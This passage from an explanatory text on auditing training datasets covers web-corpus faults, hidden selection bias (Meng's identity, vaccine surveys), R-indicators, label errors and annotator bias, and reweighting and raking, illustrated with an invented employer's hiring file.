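Filters built for one language may fail in another. The public corpus FineWeb2 uses largely the same procedure for more than a thousand languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) considers adjusting some limits for each language, such as average word length, but uses a minimum of 50 words per document for all of them. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents for faults and write each suspected fault as a rule that a computer can check.

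The agent found a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from early 2023, the network supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents. A native speaker who did not know the texts' sources judged 74% of a small sample from the network defective, compared with 8% of randomly chosen documents. Counting near-duplicates would have missed most of the network, since groups of 100 or more made up only 0.23% of the corpus.

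The native speaker's judgements supported six of the agent's seven findings. The agent was not essential, because the same AI model found at least as many confirmed faults when it just read 300 documents chosen for low language-identification scores. The rules may be the more useful advance, because Šuppa and colleagues can use them to check the whole Slovak corpus in under a second and run them again on later versions, whereas the C4 audit described a single snapshot.

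In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the region of each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 from its web address. They could assign a region to 26% of them. Even in their highest-confidence group, the region matched the one the page declared in only 41% of checks. When they grouped documents by language and region, a single website supplied more than half the documents in 34% of the groups large enough to analyse, so a large number of documents may represent only a few publishers.

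Their work also shows how auditing a small sample can create a false gap. Earlier versions of the analysis used a sample of about one-fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little text on every cultural topic. In the full corpus, all 266 combinations of region and topic met the threshold of 50 documents. This is weak evidence of good coverage, because the threshold was low and the topic labels were unreliable. When two people labelled 100 topics, they often disagreed, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answers in only 22% of cases.

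Audits of smaller languages have similar measurement problems. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Romanian web text has less about science and technology than English web text, and more about finance and food. It used a different classifier for each language, which may explain part of the difference. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that its quality filter, based on Somali Wikipedia, gives lower scores to news with many Somali names. A native speaker approved all 20 documents in a random sample from that corpus, but that result is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 14%.

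Researchers can also measure how the choice of filter affects a finished model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares models trained on differently filtered versions of one corpus. One test it uses, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, with 50% meaning no preference. Two models scored 52.0% and 59.5%, each with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. On another stereotype test, the same two models scored 60.0% and 62.8%, so the apparent size of the effect depends on the test.

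### When the developer does not disclose its corpus

Most of these checks require the corpus itself. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so they included open corpora that imitate commercial ones. Like Gururangan and colleagues, outsiders can also rebuild a filter that the developer has described. Both methods can reveal likely biases, but the developer may have used different sources or settings.

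Outsiders with suitable access to a model can test whether a particular text was in its training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from many passages to judge whether a model was trained on a whole book or paper. One of its evaluations uses 165 books, with about 34 passages from each. It treats the 105 books published by 2021 as probable training data and the 60 from 2023 as new to the model. A method could score well on this set partly by recognising older books from their subjects or style. The framework's evaluation on scientific papers is less prone to this problem because its comparison papers come from the same collection as the training papers.

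Finding one book in a corpus does not show what share of the corpus it makes up. An outsider could test a random sample of Nigerian newspaper articles, for example, and estimate how many the developer had used, after correcting for the method's error rates. That would still not show how much other text the corpus contained, how many copies of the articles the developer kept or what its filters removed. Only the developer can supply that information, and without it a buyer has no basis for accepting a claim that the corpus is representative.

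## Detecting selection that the recorded variables do not show

A developer can compare a dataset with the population only on characteristics that somebody recorded. The dataset may match the population on all of them and still be misleading, because inclusion depended on something nobody recorded. An employer's performance records have this problem when they cover only the people it hired.

Suppose the invented employer obtained a file of 10,000 applications that matched its targets for sex, age and occupation exactly. The applications came from a pool of 100,000 potential applicants, a quarter of whom were qualified. Staff had encouraged able friends to apply, so 12% of the qualified people applied, compared with 9.3% of the rest. The pattern was the same in every group.

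| | Qualified | Not qualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might have applied | 25,000 | 75,000 | 25% |
| People in the file | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| People missing from the file | 22,000 | 68,000 | 24.4% |

If the employer now advertises to all 100,000, the file will overstate the qualified share of applicants by five percentage points. Weighting by sex, age and occupation can't correct this, because each group already makes up the right share of the file.

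### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for such errors. For each person in a population of *N* people, *G* is the quantity of interest, such as 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not, and *R* is 1 if the person is in the dataset and 0 if not. The average of *R* is *f*, the share of the population in the dataset.

The dataset's average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* gives

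error = [mean(R × G) − f × mean(G)] ÷ f = covariance of R and G ÷ f.

A covariance is a correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. Since *R* is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *G* in the population. The three terms represent the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The formula assumes only that the recorded values are correct.

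Suppose a dataset contains one million of 100 million people, half the population has some trait, and the correlation between having the trait and being in the dataset is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5 ÷ √*n*, which is also 2.5 points when *n* is 400. The million records are therefore no better than a random sample of about 400, which is their effective sample size. In general, this is approximately

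effective sample size = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²).

A correlation of 0.005 matters here because so few people are in the dataset that the correlation could not exceed about 0.1 even if all of them had the trait. It means that 1.05% of people with the trait entered the dataset, compared with 0.95% of people without it, so the trait's share is 52.5% in the dataset instead of 50%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points. Collecting another million records in the same way would double both entry rates and leave the result at 52.5%, with an even narrower margin. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this effect, in which more data increases confidence in a wrong estimate.

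Covering most of the population helps. Meng compares an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1%, of whom 60% respond. The correlation in the administrative data would have to be about 26 times as large as in the survey to produce the same error. But covering even half the population may not be enough. With a correlation of 0.05, data on 115 million of 230 million eligible American voters would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

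The correlation usually can't be estimated from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. An analyst who knew the correlation could use the formula to calculate the error and the true average, which usually can't be done without information about the missing people. After an election, analysts know the true result and can calculate the correlation. Meng found that it was about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 survey.

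### Large surveys of vaccine uptake

Researchers can rarely check large surveys against an official count, but American vaccination records made this possible. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used these records to check three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first COVID-19 dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in May 2021 |
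|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. If the official count was wrong by 5%, the Facebook error could have been from 14 to 20 percentage points, which would not change the conclusion.

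The Household Pulse result is closest to the employer's problem. The Census Bureau weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, yet the error remained. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views and rural residence may have affected both vaccination and willingness to respond. Neither large survey asked about party or weighted its answers by rural residence.

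Better weighting does not explain why the smaller survey was more accurate. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's variables, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access to people who lacked it.

However, a small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records and found that 29 were significantly wrong, with 24 of those too high.

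The Facebook survey's operators disputed what its effective sample size meant in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), noting that the calculation treats wrong answers as selection. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfect random sample claim to be vaccinated, the formula would give a large correlation even though there was no selection bias. The surveys also worded their questions differently, so some of the gap between their results may come from how people answered.

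Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that an effective sample size calculated for a national average is a poor guide to how well a survey serves other purposes. They had designed the Facebook survey to detect trends and local differences. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the Facebook survey did in late March 2021.

In the employer's file, being qualified made people about 29% more likely to apply, whatever their other characteristics. This raised the odds of being qualified by the same factor for every kind of applicant, so a well-trained model would still rank people in the right order. But its scores would be too high, so a tool that invited everyone above a fixed score would invite too many people. If staff had encouraged only qualified men to apply, the ranking would also be wrong, because men would appear more likely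 to be qualified than they are.

### A small random sample as a yardstick

The most direct check is to measure the same quantity in a small random sample. The employer would list the 100,000 people, draw some at random, persuade nearly all of them to take part, and have assessors judge them by the same standard as the applicants in the file. It would then compare the share of qualified people in the sample with the share in the file.

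In a sample of 400 people, about 25% would be qualified, give or take a margin of error of 4.2 points. That would cast doubt on the file's 30%. Showing that a file is accurate enough takes a larger sample. If 30% of the population really were qualified, the employer would need to sample about 2,000 people for an 80% chance of showing that the file's figure was within three points of the true one.

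This is expensive, because the employer must find and assess people who never applied, and probably pay them. The method also assumes that the list is complete and that people who refuse to take part resemble those who agree.

Refusals can do less damage when researchers invite a small random sample. Meng shows that the error is approximately ρ × √*N* times the typical error of a random sample of the same size. Bradley and colleagues explain that *N* is the number of people at the stage where random selection breaks down. If self-selection operates among all 255 million American adults, √*N* is about 16,000. If researchers invite 2,000 people at random and half respond, √*N* is only 45. With a correlation ρ of 0.005, the error would be about 80 times the typical random-sample error in the first case and 0.2 times in the second.

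A random survey that did not measure the outcome is less useful. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) describes using such a survey to estimate each person's chance of entering a non-random dataset, then giving more weight to people who were unlikely to enter. The estimates use only variables found in both sources, so the weights can't correct for selection on anything else.

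### Following up missing people and comparing late entrants

The employer could instead study only the people missing from the file. It would draw a random sample of them, measure the share qualified and combine the two groups:

population share = f × share in the file + (1 − f) × share among missing people

Here the weighted average is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 24.4% ≈ 25%. As with the voluntary survey of applicants' sex, following up persistently with a few hundred randomly chosen people is better than sending one message to all 90,000. The method requires a list of the missing people, which someone who scraped a dataset from the web rarely has.

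Even a high response rate leaves some doubt. If 80% of the sample took part and 24.4% of those were qualified, the population share could be anywhere from 20.6% to 38.6%, depending on how many of the people who refused were qualified. This range does not account for sampling error.

A much easier check is to compare people who entered the dataset early with those who entered late, which takes almost no work if the file contains dates. In a survey, the late group might be people who answered only after several reminders. If 33% of the employer's first 5,000 applicants were qualified but only 27% of the last 5,000 were, the share might be even lower among people who never applied.

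This method assumes, however, that late entrants resemble people who never entered. Someone who applied on the last day knew about the job, while many of the missing people may never have heard of it. Timing can also have other causes, such as when a university course ended. A clear trend is a reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the dataset is representative.

### R-indicators

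Survey organisations often judge a survey by its response rate, but a high rate does not guarantee a balanced sample. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed measuring how much the chance of responding varies between people. An analyst estimates each person's chance from recorded variables and calculates the standard deviation of these chances, *S*. The R-indicator is

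R = 1 − 2S.

R equals 1 if everyone has the same estimated chance of being kept in the dataset. For example, the employer's original file kept 6,200 of 7,000 men's applications (88.6%) and 3,800 of 5,000 women's (76.0%). The standard deviation of these chances across all 12,000 applicants is 0.062, so R is 0.88. Software can also calculate partial indicators. *weightflow* (2026), an article about a survey-weighting package, recommends them for finding the variable behind an imbalance.

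The calculation takes little work if the analyst has the same variables for respondents and non-respondents, as *Estimation of an indicator of the representativeness of survey response* assumes. If the analyst knows nothing about individual non-respondents, the method in *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information* (Bianchi, Shlomo and colleagues, 2019) uses population totals instead. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) warns that response probabilities are undefined when nobody drew a sample, which is the case for much training data.

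A high R can also be misleading when few people respond. If two equally large groups respond at rates of 12% and 8%, *S* is only 0.02 and R is 0.96, although one group is 50% more likely to respond than the other. Dividing *S* by the average response rate gives 0.2, which makes the imbalance easier to see.

More seriously, R-indicators can't detect selection on unrecorded characteristics. In the file that matches on sex, age and occupation, every group applied at a rate of 10%, so an analyst using those three variables would get a perfect R of 1 despite the five-point error. R-indicators are useful for finding which groups to follow up, but a good score is not evidence against hidden selection.

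### How strong hidden selection would have to be

When an employer can't measure hidden selection, it can calculate how much of it would overturn its conclusion. The file covers a tenth of the population, and 30% of the people in it are qualified. Without any assumptions about everyone else, the qualified share of the population could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

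A more useful approach starts with the acceptance margin. Suppose the employer would accept an error of up to three points, so the true share must be at least 27%. The ratio of the qualified people's chance of entry to everyone else's is the odds of being qualified in the file divided by the odds in the population:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.27 ÷ 0.73) = 1.16

If qualified people were more than 16% more likely to apply than others, the file would fail. The employer can ask whether that is plausible, given how it advertised and how many people heard of the job from staff. The calculation takes minutes, but someone still has to justify an upper limit on the ratio of the two application rates, which can't be estimated from the dataset. Under the presumption of bias, an employer that can't rule out a ratio above 1.16 has not shown that its file is representative.

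A similar dataset whose true average later became known may suggest a plausible limit. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans taken before the 2024 election. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the unweighted sample still underestimated Trump's vote. Correcting it with the average correlation from the 2016 survey reduced the typical error across states from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlation was almost the same in both years, −0.0045 in 2016 and −0.0044 among all respondents in 2024. An employer that had changed how it recruited could not rely on an old figure in this way.

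Another method uses the observed differences between a sample and its population to estimate how large the unobserved differences might be. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) applies this method to the two large vaccine surveys in four steps.

1. Use respondents' age, sex, education, race and ethnicity to predict whether they were vaccinated.
2. Compare the average prediction for respondents with the average for the population, using census data.
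3. Multiply this gap by a factor that depends on the assumed type of selection, and shift the estimate for missing people accordingly.
4. Repeat for every assumption, from entry that depends only on the recorded characteristics to entry that depends only on vaccination itself.

If *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the outcome, the factor ranges from *r* to 1 ÷ *r*. With a correlation of 0.5 it ranges from 0.5 to 2, and with 0.25 from 0.25 to 4, so weaker predictions give a wider range of answers. For vaccination, the intervals included the official figure in every wave of both surveys. The intervals for reluctance to be vaccinated, which was harder to predict, were 30 to 40 points wide on average.

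The method is easy to apply because it needs only the dataset and population averages. But it assumes that hidden selection also makes the recorded variables differ from the population. If the dataset already matches the population on all of them, the gap in step 2 is zero, so the correction is zero whatever factor is used. The method would therefore leave the five-point error in the employer's matched file unchanged.

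## Checking the accuracy of records and labels

A dataset can include the right people but record wrong information about them. Its accuracy depends on whether someone recorded each value correctly, whether other competent judges would have given the same value, and whether the value measures what the user cares about. In the invented employer's file, "not invited" correctly records what managers did, and other managers might well have agreed, yet 342 of the women with that label were qualified. A label can therefore pass checks for recording errors and agreement between judges and still be unsuitable for training.

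### Errors in the records

The easiest checks look for values that can't be true. Software can flag a date of birth that makes an applicant six years old, or a degree that ended before it began, but not a plausible mistake, such as three years of experience typed as eight.

The employer should count missing values separately for each group. Suppose men and women both have eight years of experience on average, but the field is blank for 4% of men and 12% of women. If the software treats a blank as zero, the averages fall to 7.7 years for men and 7.0 for women, creating a false difference between the groups. Also, if managers tended to reject incomplete forms, a model would learn to reject them too.

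To find mistakes that look plausible, the employer can check a random sample of records against an independent source, for example by asking universities to confirm 300 degrees. If all 300 are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time. If 12 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, give or take 2.2 percentage points. The source must be independent because a personnel database that copied its entries from the application forms will contain the same mistakes.

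Becker and colleagues point out that most measures of accuracy require a trusted reference of this kind. They also warn against the common practice of judging data by how well a model trained on it performs. A model that has learned the managers' bias will score well when the developer tests it on the same managers' decisions.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

Developers compare models on public test sets, and for years many treated the labels in these sets as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten of these sets for wrong labels. For each example, a model that had not seen its label estimated the probability of every possible label. A program flagged the examples where the model most strongly favoured a different label from the one given. Five online workers then examined each flagged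 example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Flagged examples checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.1% |

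The average across the ten sets was at least 3.3%. This figure is a minimum because nobody checked the examples the program had not flagged.

A newer count of ImageNet's label errors is about twice as high. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none, so the counts may differ partly because the teams defined errors differently.

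Error rates vary even more among tests for language models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some of the revised questions didn't have a wrong answer but were ambiguous or left out necessary information. By contrast, *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, contain errors. It also cites an audit of fourteen Arabic tests that removed no more than 3.1% of the items from any one test. A developer therefore has to measure a dataset's error rate rather than assume a typical one.

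Checking examples where models disagree with the labels is an efficient way to find errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the new annotation, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. But a list of suspicious cases doesn't give the error rate for the whole dataset, and it leaves out any error the model has learned to repeat. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones.

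This weakness could mislead the invented employer. A model trained on its managers' decisions would score qualified men above qualified women. If a program ranked rejected applicants by how strongly the model disagreed with the rejection, all 186 qualified men would come before any of the 342 qualified women. A reviewer with time for only 186 cases would conclude that all the managers' mistakes had been against men.

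### Agreement between judges

Many labels are judgements, such as whether an applicant is qualified or a comment is offensive, and no register exists to check them against. The usual test is to have two people separately judge the same cases, such as a set of 100 applications.

| | Rater B: qualified | Rater B: not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: qualified | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: not qualified | 5 | 65 | 70 |
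| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 applications, but they would have agreed on many by chance. If each had handed out the same number of verdicts at random, both would have chosen "qualified" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and "not qualified" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, which makes 60% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, or about 0.63.

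Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Guo reports that two independent relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. One found 11.1% of labels wrong and the other 15.7%, so chance alone would give about 77% agreement. Kappa is therefore only about 0.4, which suggests that even people correcting labels often disagree about which ones are wrong.

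A low kappa usually means that the criteria are vague or the cases are hard. The employer should calculate it separately for men and women, because raters who agree less about women may be applying a standard that fits women's careers badly. It should report the plain percentage of agreement too, since kappa also changes with the share of applicants who are qualified.

### Judges who share a prejudice

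Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose two managers assess the same 100 women, 30 of whom are qualified. Both managers reject anyone with a career break, so they turn away the same nine qualified women and invite only the other 21. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet nine of the 79 rejections are wrong. Adding a third manager with the same habit would make the labels look even more reliable. Volkov and colleagues point out that majority votes reduce random errors but not biases that annotators share.

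*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that annotators of widely used datasets tended to label tweets as toxic when they contained features of African American English. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive. The wording of the tweets was the same, so at least part of the problem came from how annotators judged them.

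Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). In 2022, Sap and colleagues compared annotators' labels with their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

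The problem has persisted since these findings. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a public toxicity classifier gave tweets in African American English an average score of 0.28, against 0.15 for Standard American English. The two sets contained different tweets, so differences in content may explain some of the gap.

Choosing different annotators changes the labels, but not always in the same direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. For content about Asian people, outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than Asian annotators did. A developer therefore has to decide whose judgement the label should represent before checking whether the label is accurate.

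Replacing human annotators with language models does not avoid shared prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and had 19 models from nine organisations label them. All 19 rated the African American English versions as less professional, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The set of texts is small, but the results show that labels can be biased even when nearly all models agree on them.

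### When the label measures the wrong thing

An accurate, undisputed label can still measure something other than what the user cares about. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital, along with their medical records and costs. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme offering extra help from nurses and doctors to people with complex needs.

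The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then compared the health of patients who had the same score. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Costs did not reflect this difference because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per patient each year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

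To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same information, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

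| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models' overall performance was fairly similar, but changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

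Diagnoses of chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient has to see a doctor to get one. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the study understates the bias. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern as the diagnoses, which strengthens the conclusion.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure of need. That is true of a check on whether sicker patients cost more overall, because they do. Comparing a second measure of need between groups with the same score exposed the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and a developer can answer it with this kind of comparison.

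### A blind re-rating of past decisions

The hypothetical employer can make the same comparison by taking men and women labelled "not invited" and measuring how many of each were qualified. People who don't know what the managers decided need to judge the applicants again.

1. Write down what counts as qualified for each post.
2. Draw 400 rejected men and 400 rejected women at random, and mix in 100 invited applicants of each sex, so that raters can't assume that every application failed.
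3. Remove names, photographs, pronouns, managers' notes and the original decisions, then shuffle the applications.
4. Have two raters judge each application separately and a third settle disagreements, without telling any of them what the audit is meant to test.
5. After the ratings are complete, ask the raters to guess each applicant's sex.

Suppose the raters find 16 of the rejected men and 46 of the rejected women qualified. These are 4% and 11.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

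√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400 + 0.115 × 0.885 ÷ 400) = 0.0187,

so the 95% interval is 7.5 ± 3.7, or roughly 4 to 11 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation.

The gap alone does not prove that managers treated qualified women worse. If far more of the women than the men had been qualified, fair managers would also have left more qualified women among the rejected. The employer can settle this by applying the two percentages to everyone the managers rejected and adding the people they invited.

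| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4,526 | 3,002 |
| Estimated qualified among them | 181 | 345 |
| Invited | 1,674 | 798 |
| Estimated share of qualified applicants invited | 90% | 70% |

The estimated gap is 20 points, and the employer's specification allows five. Even if the true percentages were as close together as their separate 95% intervals allow, the gap would be about 10 points. The calculation assumes that everyone the managers invited was qualified, so the raters also assess some invited applicants to check this. If they approve all 100 of the invited women they assess, probably fewer than 3% of all invited women are unqualified.

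Raters also make mistakes. In Guo's study, the estimated share of wrong labels in part of an image test set was 41% based on one annotator's blind labels, and 57% after correcting for the errors that annotator had missed. The employer can estimate how often its own raters miss errors by including some applications whose correct rating is well established.

### If the new raters share the old bias

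Removing names leaves other proxies for sex, such as part-time work or a turn of phrase. If raters guess applicants' sex correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Törnberg's results show that wording can affect ratings more than names do. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable on average when only the name differed, but rated the writer of the African American English version as less hireable, by an average of about 30 percentage points, when only the dialect differed. For covering letters, the employer could have someone else extract the relevant facts into a standard form, so that raters never see the original wording.

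Even perfect blinding does not remove bias in the criteria. If the raters, like the managers, think a career break shows a lack of commitment, they will reject the same women without knowing they are women.

Suppose the new raters overlook 30% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men in the sample. They would find about 8% of the rejected women and 3.6% of the rejected men qualified, and the gap would shrink from 7.5 points to about 4.5. If they overlooked the same people the managers had overlooked, they would find nobody qualified among the rejected, and the audit would detect no bias. A large gap is therefore strong evidence of label bias, but a small gap is reassuring only if the employer has reason to trust the raters.

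The employer can test the raters with pairs of invented applications that differ only in one detail, such as a career break, showing each rater one version from each pair. If the raters approve the version with the break less often, the employer knows that they penalise it, but not whether they are wrong to do so. To find that out, the employer needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of an application, such as scores from a work test that it offers to a random sample of rejected applicants and marks against a fixed key. The test must closely resemble the job, because otherwise it will also be a poor measure of how well applicants would do the work.

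## Correcting, restricting or refusing a dataset that fails

In the hypothetical employer's file of 10,000 applications, women make up 38% of applicants instead of 46%, and past managers invited 90% of the qualified men but only 70% of the qualified women. Correcting the share of women can leave the gap in invitation rates unchanged, so the employer has to choose a suitable remedy for each fault.

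| Fault | What can fix it | What will not |
|---|---|---|
| A group has the wrong share but plenty of records | Reweighting, or collecting more records from that group | More records in the same proportions |
| A kind of case is missing or nearly so | Collecting real examples | Reweighting |
| Labels are wrong more often for one group | Relabelling, or choosing a different label | More records labelled in the same way |
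| Something unrecorded affected who entered | A random sample as a yardstick, or a narrower claim | Weights based on recorded characteristics |

### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some records count for more than others. A record's weight is its group's target share divided by that group's share of the file. Each woman's record therefore gets a weight of 1.21 (0.46 ÷ 0.38) and each man's a weight of 0.87 (0.54 ÷ 0.62). The training procedure multiplies each record's error by its weight, so the 3,800 women have as much influence as 4,600 would without weighting.

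Weighted estimates are less precise because they lean more heavily on fewer people. If *p* is a group's share of the file and *q* its target share, a formula in *The Global Representativeness Index* gives

effective sample size = n ÷ Σ(q² ÷ p) = 10,000 ÷ (0.46² ÷ 0.38 + 0.54² ÷ 0.62) ≈ 9,740.

Losing the equivalent of 260 records is a small sacrifice for the right share of women. But the weights don't correct the labels. The women's 798 invitations now count as 966 out of 4,600, so their invitation rate is still 21%.

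Another method, by Kamiran and Calders, does change the invitation rates. It weights each combination of group and label so that group and label are unrelated. In the employer's file, the weights would be 1.18 for an invited woman, 0.95 for a rejected woman, 0.92 for an invited man and 1.03 for a rejected man. Both sexes would then have a weighted invitation rate of 24.7%. However, the 342 qualified women whom managers rejected would still have the label "not invited". A model that could recognise qualified applicants and used their sex as an input would score qualified women at about 0.74 and qualified men at 0.89. The men would still rank first, although the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.

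Reweighting can also do harm when groups really differ. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a medical condition that affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of everyone else, with accurate labels. After reweighting, models missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

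Weights may also have little lasting effect on a large neural network. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. The network learned to tell the rare digits apart by about step 70 of training with weights, and by step 183 without weights. But a large enough network can eventually fit every record exactly, and a weight has no effect when the error it multiplies is zero. A developer who reweights data for such a network should check that the results differ from those of unweighted training.

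### Raking several characteristics

When several characteristics differ from their target proportions, an analyst can adjust the weights for one at a time and repeat until all of them match. This is called raking, by analogy with smoothing soil by raking it in two directions. Suppose 20% of the employer's applicants are aged 50 or over, including 600 women and 1,400 men, and the target is 30%.

| Step | Women | Aged 50 or over |
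|---|---|---|
| Original file | 38.0% | 20.0% |
| Adjust for sex | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| Adjust for age | 44.9% | 30.0% |
| Adjust for sex again | 46.0% | 29.9% |
| Adjust for age again | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous one, but less each time. *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data* (Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel, 2009) reports that raking usually settles after 3 to 10 rounds.

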